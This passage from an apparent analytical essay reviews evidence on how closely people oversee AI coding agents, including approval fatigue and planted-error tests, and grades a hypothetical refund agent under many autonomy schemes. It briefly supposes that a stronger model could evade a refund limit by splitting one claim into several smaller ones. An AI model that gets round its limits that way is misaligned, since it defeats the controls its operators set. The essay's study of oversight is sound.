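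The trend may also partly reflect who the experienced users are. The analysis covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

The API data cover many more kinds of agent but show less about each. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of actions overall, 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because checks found that Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. But Anthropic can't link separate API requests into sessions or see what customers do with the results, so it may miss a person who reviews the work later.

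In June 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from people it rated as experts at the task, compared with five for novices.

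Counting decisions measures decision authority more directly than timing turns does. But the shares don't measure how much each decision mattered, and they count a choice the user deliberately left to the agent the same as one the user never noticed. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and it is presumably where agents have the most autonomy.

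### An independent check

Few outsiders can check these results, because the logs belong to the companies. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, got around this by collecting almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish theirs. Their Claude Code results match Anthropic's in some ways but not others:

| Measure | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
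| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Longest one in 1,000 turns | Over 45 minutes at the peak | 55 minutes or more |
| User interrupts | 5% to 9% of turns, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns |
| Agent stops to ask | More often than users interrupt | About 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt |

The last row matters most. Anthropic presents the agent's questions as an important kind of oversight, since an agent that recognises its own uncertainty limits its own autonomy. In the independent data, users had to do more of the oversight themselves. The two studies covered different people and months, and the programmers who share their sessions are early adopters, so neither result clearly applies to agents in general. But a regulator shouldn't rely on an agent to ask for help when it needs to.

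Baumann and colleagues also counted how often users pushed back after the agent had finished, which a count of interruptions leaves out. Users did so after about 46% of prompts, usually by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Someone who never interrupts may therefore still be checking the work.

Frequent pushback doesn't guarantee good checking. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote practically all of the code as when they wrote some of it themselves. Yet an automated scan found that code from sessions where the agent wrote practically all of it introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves.

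### Trust or inattention?

Approval rates are similarly ambiguous. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user might approve nearly as many. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they do read what they consider important.

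Separating trust from inattention requires knowing which requests deserved a refusal. For a coding study, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

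The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The drop to 5% could be partly because careless people get through more requests. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in human approval looking ineffective. Even allowing for these objections, the result is too low to support the idea that approving each step keeps a person in control.

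Programmers' own accounts support this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

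In the survey, 77% of respondents also said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People who volunteer for such a survey may not be typical, and few like to admit carelessness. Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. For example, an agent that stops asking about any action its user has approved 20 times could be learning from approvals the user gave when least attentive.

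For an auditor, this means an agent's real level of autonomy can be higher than the level in its settings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that a firm claiming to have a human in the loop should support that claim with review times, edit and rejection rates, and samples of reviewers' work. The firm should also insert some incorrect proposals, like the deliberate errors that Spain's AI agency suggests for training, and block them before they can do harm. The approval step is a formality if reviewers approve an €80,000 payment in two seconds and miss most of the planted errors.

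The planted errors provide the best evidence but take the most work, and reviewers may become more careful once they learn about them. Approval times are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a fast approval might come from someone who watched the agent all along.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published far more about its agent's use than most developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records in 45 categories what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

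The AI Agent Index grades autonomy on the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, each defined by the user's role. That paper's lead author, Kevin Feng, also worked on the Index. The Index's *Further Details* page puts agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5, where the user can do little once the work has begun. Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 during set-up and at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. A company that judged a business agent by its set-up screen would greatly overestimate how much people are involved when it runs.

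Developers disclose much less about safety than about features. They had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. There was no public information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents. Four agents that work unattended had no documented way for a user to stop them. These agents may well have an undocumented stop button, but a customer choosing between products couldn't know that.

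These figures describe agents that were already fairly autonomous, because Staufer and colleagues included only those at level 2 or above. They treated this threshold as equivalent to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "intermediate" autonomy, although an agent that needs input only for critical decisions sounds closer to level 4, where the user acts as an approver. Even researchers who know both scales well have trouble converting between them.

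The grades can also go out of date suddenly when a product's default settings change. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code to approve each action, unless they had chosen that setting themselves. An automated check now blocks actions it classifies as risky and allows the rest. The 20% and 40% automatic approval rates from February describe use under the old default. If the new rates are higher, that won't be evidence that users trust the agent more, since many will never have changed the setting.

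## One agent under every scheme: what the cases share and where they differ

A new default setting let Claude Code take more actions without approval. Under some schemes this made it more autonomous, while under others its level stayed the same. These disagreements are easier to identify by classifying one hypothetical agent under every scheme.

A British retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund claims. The agent reads the customer's messages and checks the order and delivery records. It pays or refuses claims of up to £100 by itself. For larger claims, it makes a recommendation and waits for a supervisor's approval. The supervisor also reads a log of the small claims every evening. The agent resolves about half of the cases that take an experienced clerk two hours, and a larger share of the shorter ones. It has only the tools its developer gave it, runs in a container, and stops after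 a fixed number of steps.

Nobody wrote the driving or weapons rules for refunds, so this table applies each scheme's reasoning and ignores its legal scope:

| Scheme | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (SAE J3016) | Level 4 | Within its limit, the agent does the whole job unwatched. A claim above the limit can wait safely, like a car on the hard shoulder |
| Weapons (US directive) | Autonomous | It chooses which small claims to pay without further intervention, and one autonomous mode is enough |
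| Aviation (EASA) | Level 3A | It decides and acts, and alerts a human only about large claims |
| EU AI Act | AI system, not high-risk | It infers its decisions, but refunds are not a listed high-risk use |
| Data-protection law | Small claims solely automated, large ones not | A human considers only the large claims before the decision |
| China's three classes | Small claims autonomous, large ones need authorisation | The retailer is the user, and keeps decisions such as the size of the limit for itself |
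| Capability (time horizon) | Two hours | It succeeds at half of the two-hour cases |
| User roles (Feng and colleagues) | Level 4, approver | It asks a person only about the important decisions |
| UK regulators' levels (DRCF) | Operator | It completes a limited workflow |
| Code inspection (Cihon and colleagues) | Mostly middle grades | It has fixed tools, a container, a step limit and a log |

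Several of these results are debatable. The agent could be placed at driving level 3 because a human has to take over the large claims, although the supervisor can do that the next morning, while a level 3 driver may have only seconds. Under the aviation scheme, the agent's handling of small claims alone is closer to level 3B, because nobody can overrule the agent in time. Data-protection law's limits on automated decisions usually don't apply to a loss as minor as £60, but a customer could argue that refusing money the retailer owes has a legal effect. The DRCF lists opening and closing help-desk tickets as an example of an operator's work, and handling refunds is similar. The next level up, collaborator, also partly fits, because a collaborator needs approval for high-impact decisions.

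"Level 4" appears twice in the table. On the driving scale it means the agent doesn't need a human to keep things safe, while on the user's scale it means a human approves what matters.

The weapons directive classifies the whole agent by the kind of claim it handles with less supervision, while data-protection law and China's policy classify the two kinds of claim separately.

### Changing one thing at a time

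Suppose one of three things changes in the original arrangement. The retailer could install a stronger model, with a time horizon of 16 hours, and leave the permissions alone. It could keep the old model and remove the refund limit, so that the agent settles every claim. Or the model and the formal rules could stay the same while the supervisor starts approving every request without reading it.

| Scheme | Stronger model | No refund limit | Unread approvals |
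|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Same | Level 5, if the agent has no other limits | Same |
| Weapons | Same | Same | Same |
| Aviation | Same | Level 3B | Same |
| EU AI Act | Same | Same | Same |
| Data-protection law | Same | Large claims become solely automated | Large claims become solely automated |
| China's classes | Same | Large claims become autonomous | Same on paper |
| Capability | 16 hours | Same | Same |
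| User roles | Same | Level 5, observer | Same |
| UK regulators' levels | Same | Same | Same |
| Code inspection | Same | Higher grade for human involvement, if the limit was in the code | Same |

Giving the agent a stronger model changes its rating only on the capability scale. That is mostly appropriate, because the agent's permissions have not changed. But the earlier tests may no longer apply, which is why a weapon whose algorithms change can need a new approval even if its class stays the same.

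A stronger model might also be better at getting around a badly designed limit, for example by splitting a £300 claim into three £100 refunds. China's policy, in Geopolitechs' translation, calls for "embedded rules and behavioral guardrails" to keep agents within the law. A useful rule here would be for the payment system to cap the total refund for each order, whatever the agent tries.

Removing the limit changes six of the ten results. The weapons class doesn't change because the agent already counted as autonomous when it could pay only £100. Starting the strictest class so low is cautious, but it puts agents with a £100 limit and a £10,000 limit in the same class. The UK regulators' level also stays the same, because the DRCF bases its levels mostly on features of the software and describes spending limits and approval steps as safety controls that often accompany more autonomous systems.

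If the supervisor approves claims without reading them, only the result under data-protection law changes, but the retailer can lose as much money as if it had removed the limit. Suppose it gets 500 large claims a month, averaging £300, and the agent would wrongly pay 4% of them. That is 20 mistakes, or £6,000. A supervisor who catches half of them saves £3,000, which the retailer loses if it removes the limit or if the supervisor stops reading.

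The main practical difference is that a supervisor who approves without reading can start reading again at any time. Even under data-protection law, the classification affects a customer only after someone discovers that the approvals are a formality.

Three of the schemes give the same result in every case, but other changes to the agent would change those results. If the agent began to offer store credit and judged customers' creditworthiness, it could become high-risk under the EU AI Act, even with the same refund limit. If the refund limit fell to zero, the agent would be semi-autonomous under the weapons directive's definitions. If the agent began looking for faulty products and arranging replacements without a prompt, the UK regulators would probably call it a collaborator.

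### Who decides, and what follows

The schemes also differ in who applies them and whether the result has any consequences:

| Scheme | What changes the result | Who decides, and when | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | The division of work, and the conditions the design covers | Manufacturer, at the design stage | Permits and crash reports, where laws use the levels |
| Weapons | Whether a human selects the target | Department of Defense, before development and before use | Senior review |
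| Aviation | When a human can overrule the system | Developer, with EASA checking, before approval | More to prove at higher levels |
| EU AI Act | What the system is for | Provider, before sale; regulators can disagree | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Data-protection law | Whether a human really takes part | The organisation deciding, and later perhaps a court | A right to contest the decision |
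| China's classes | Which decisions the agent takes alone | Not settled | Nothing binding |
| Capability | What the model can do | Developer or outside tester, before or after release | Extra safeguards, if the developer promised them |
| User roles | When the design involves the user | Developer, at the design stage | Nothing binding |
| UK regulators' levels | Initiative and scope | Nobody in particular | Nothing binding |
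| Code inspection | Settings in the code | Researchers, once the code exists | Nothing binding |

China's classes, the user roles, the UK regulators' levels and code inspection are the only schemes written specifically for AI agents, and none of them has a binding consequence. The schemes with legal force were mostly written for older problems, such as dangerous cars and unfair loan refusals. The British retailer could therefore change its supervisor's role from approver to observer without breaking a rule about levels, though it would still be responsible under consumer law for the agent's mistakes.

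Some of the blind spots come from when the assessment is made. A manufacturer or developer who sets a level at the design stage can't know whether a supervisor will be reading the requests a year later. A court can examine what happened, but only after customers have lost money.

### Separate scales for capability and permission

One response is to use two scales instead of a single number. In their framework for ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues rate what an agent can do on five capability levels (C1 to C5) and what it is allowed to do on five autonomy levels (A1 to A5).

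The refund agent is probably at C3, the level for agents that plan and use tools to complete tasks people have defined. It runs at A3, where actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with something that limits the damage. A human approves large claims, and the £100 limit restricts the damage from small ones.

With a stronger model, the agent might rise to C4 and stay at A3. Removing the limit would take it to A4, where people set goals and constraints in advance but don't approve individual actions. However, a C3 agent can't go above A3, a rule that a single scale can't express. The retailer would therefore need a better model before it could remove the limit, and its reviewers would still have to accept the risk.

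The evidence comes from two systems at Zheng and colleagues' own company. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is at C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other supports engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but runs at A2, only giving advice, because engineers can't easily undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

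These two deployments mainly show that people can apply the framework, although Zheng and colleagues say they demonstrate its effectiveness. Two examples can't establish that the company chose the right levels, or that another team would have chosen the same ones. The company expects to learn about consistency between teams as more projects go through the process.

Grading a system's parts separately can understate the level of the whole. Each sub-agent in the drilling-data system is at C3, but together they can diagnose a gap and then repair it, which puts the whole system at C4.

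The capability ceiling is less convincing for simple software. A ten-line program that refunds every parcel more than a week late, up to £20, has hardly any capability in this sense. The ceiling would therefore hold it to A1, where it could act only when a person calls on it, yet it would be reasonable to run it unattended. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their table.

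### Authority and the evidence for it

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, the survey of AI that keeps computer services running, has no such ceiling and defines autonomy by authority alone. Its levels run from L0, for software that only analyses data, to L4, for a "bounded closed loop" that carries out pre-approved, reversible actions by itself. If the retailer could cancel or recover mistaken payments, the late-parcel program could be at L4, and so could the refund agent, because of its small claims. Without a refund limit, the agent would fit no level, since even L4 requires fixed boundaries.

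The survey grades evidence separately. Testing the retailer's agent on invented claims would be graded E1, rerunning last year's real claims E2, and a live deployment or user study E3. E4 would require a controlled comparison, such as randomly assigning claims to the agent or to clerks and counting the wrong payments and complaints for each group.

Of the 22 systems based on language models that the survey graded, 14 only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could act. Both of those were at L4, and neither had E4 evidence. One of them, Nissist, works somewhat like the refund agent. It carries out the actions its tools support and passes the rest to engineers. Its evidence was a study with 20 engineers and five incidents. The only E4 result in the wider literature the survey covered came from Narya, an older system with a narrow set of preventive actions. Its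 developers measured it in production for 15 months.

This is better support for separating capability from authority than two case studies, because many of the systems could diagnose faults that they had no power to fix. It is still one research team's grading of one field. A drawback of the evidence scale is that nobody can get E4 evidence about payments without letting the agent make some. A retailer could limit the risk by running the comparison only on small claims, but the results wouldn't justify letting the agent settle large ones.

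### Eight axes

Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, go much further and grade a system from 0 to 5 on eight axes:

- how little of its behaviour people specified in advance;
- how well it adapts to uncertainty and change;
- the breadth of its tasks;
- the depth of its tasks;
- the variety of its surroundings;
- how fast and how much those surroundings change;
- its independence from human intervention;
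- its independence from human oversight.

The eight grades form a shape on a radar chart, which is meant to show combinations that a single level hides, such as a rigid system in surroundings that change quickly. For example, the refund agent might work well until a Christmas sale brings different return rules for every product. It would then be much more likely to make mistakes, even though its permissions hadn't changed.

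Separating intervention from oversight is also useful here. Porter and colleagues criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for merging them. Because of the evening log, the small claims are at level 4 for independence from oversight, which means regular checks after the event. Independence from intervention is harder to grade, because an agent whose supervisor approves one claim in 20 could fit either level 2 or level 4. Level 2 is for a system that needs occasional intervention to work at its best, while level 4 is for one that needs only occasional intervention even over long periods.

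Removing the refund limit would raise the grade for independence from intervention, and a stronger model might raise the grades for adapting and for depth. If the supervisor approved requests without reading them, the grades would stay the same, because Porter and colleagues grade a system as people intend it to operate. They suggest comparing that intended shape with the system in use, but the retailer would first have to measure how carefully its supervisor reads. The scheme also has no axis for how much harm a mistake would do, so raising the limit from £100 to £10,000 would change the grades only if it changed how often the agent needed help.

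Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the framework, half of them in healthcare, and 15 saw a potential use for it in their work. In the second round, at least 89% rated each axis as needing "some effort" or less. This is decent evidence that people can fill in the chart and like the result. But the study measured usability and usefulness, not whether different people would give the same system the same grades. Some participants had trouble choosing between neighbouring levels, especially for breadth and depth.

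Disagreement between assessors matters more with eight axes than with two. If two assessors agreed 90% of the time on each axis, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on both grades in a two-axis scheme 81% of the time, but on all eight grades in an eight-axis scheme only 43% of the time. Six levels on eight axes also allow 6<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.7 million, combinations of grades. A regulator couldn't write a rule for each, so it would have to pick a few axes or set cut-offs, and companies would then argue about those choices.

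Porter and colleagues advise assessors to choose the higher level when in doubt and to work in teams with different expertise. This is reasonable for a hospital buying a robot, but a small shop is unlikely to assemble a team to grade its refund software. The 16 participants, none of whom had a legal background, had mixed opinions on using the framework to settle legal liability.

### A grade for each permission

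Other proposals attach the grade to a particular action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently the action may go ahead. The refund agent may take part in every refund, but it is at A3 (acting alone within set limits) for claims up to £100 and at A2 (acting only after approval) for larger ones. This describes the arrangement better than any single level could. However, in ExxonMobil's scheme an agent at A2 only gives advice, so a contract that mentions "A2" would also have to name the scheme.

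Someone still has to choose the limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing a level for each class of task, at the point where the expected harm balances the cost of review. For refunds, this takes one line of arithmetic. If a review costs *c*, the agent is wrong in a share *e* of claims, and the supervisor catches a share *d* of the mistakes, then a review is worth its cost for claims above

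*c* / (*e* × *d*)

With a review cost of £2, an error rate of 4% and a supervisor who catches half of the mistakes, the limit is £100. With a stronger model that is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would be £400. If the supervisor reads nothing, *d* is zero, and no claim is large enough to make the approval step worthwhile.

The formula counts only the retailer's losses from wrong payments, so it omits the customer's loss when the agent refuses a valid claim. Fraudsters who learn the limit will claim £99. Still, the formula requires the retailer to estimate how well its supervisor works, which most of the schemes don't.

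The retailer could also make mistakes easier to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* ranks payments at the top of its five-level scale of what an agent can affect, because they are hard to undo, and pending records one level lower. If small refunds stayed pending until the supervisor had read the evening log, the supervisor could cancel a bad one before any money moved. Customers would wait up to a day longer.

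Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose granting permission for one robot, one kind of task and one site at a time, based on the robot's performance under supervision. Their example for a care institution requires at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in the minimum period. A robot with that record could still have a true rate as high as about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, at 95% confidence, nearly five times the limit. Eide and Holt, who work for the company behind the scheme, say the thresholds are unvalidated proposals.

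Under a rule like this, the refund agent could qualify for a higher limit only because nobody was checking it. A supervisor who approves everything unread never intervenes, so the agent's record would be perfect. Before raising the limit, the retailer would also have to test whether the supervisor catches planted errors.
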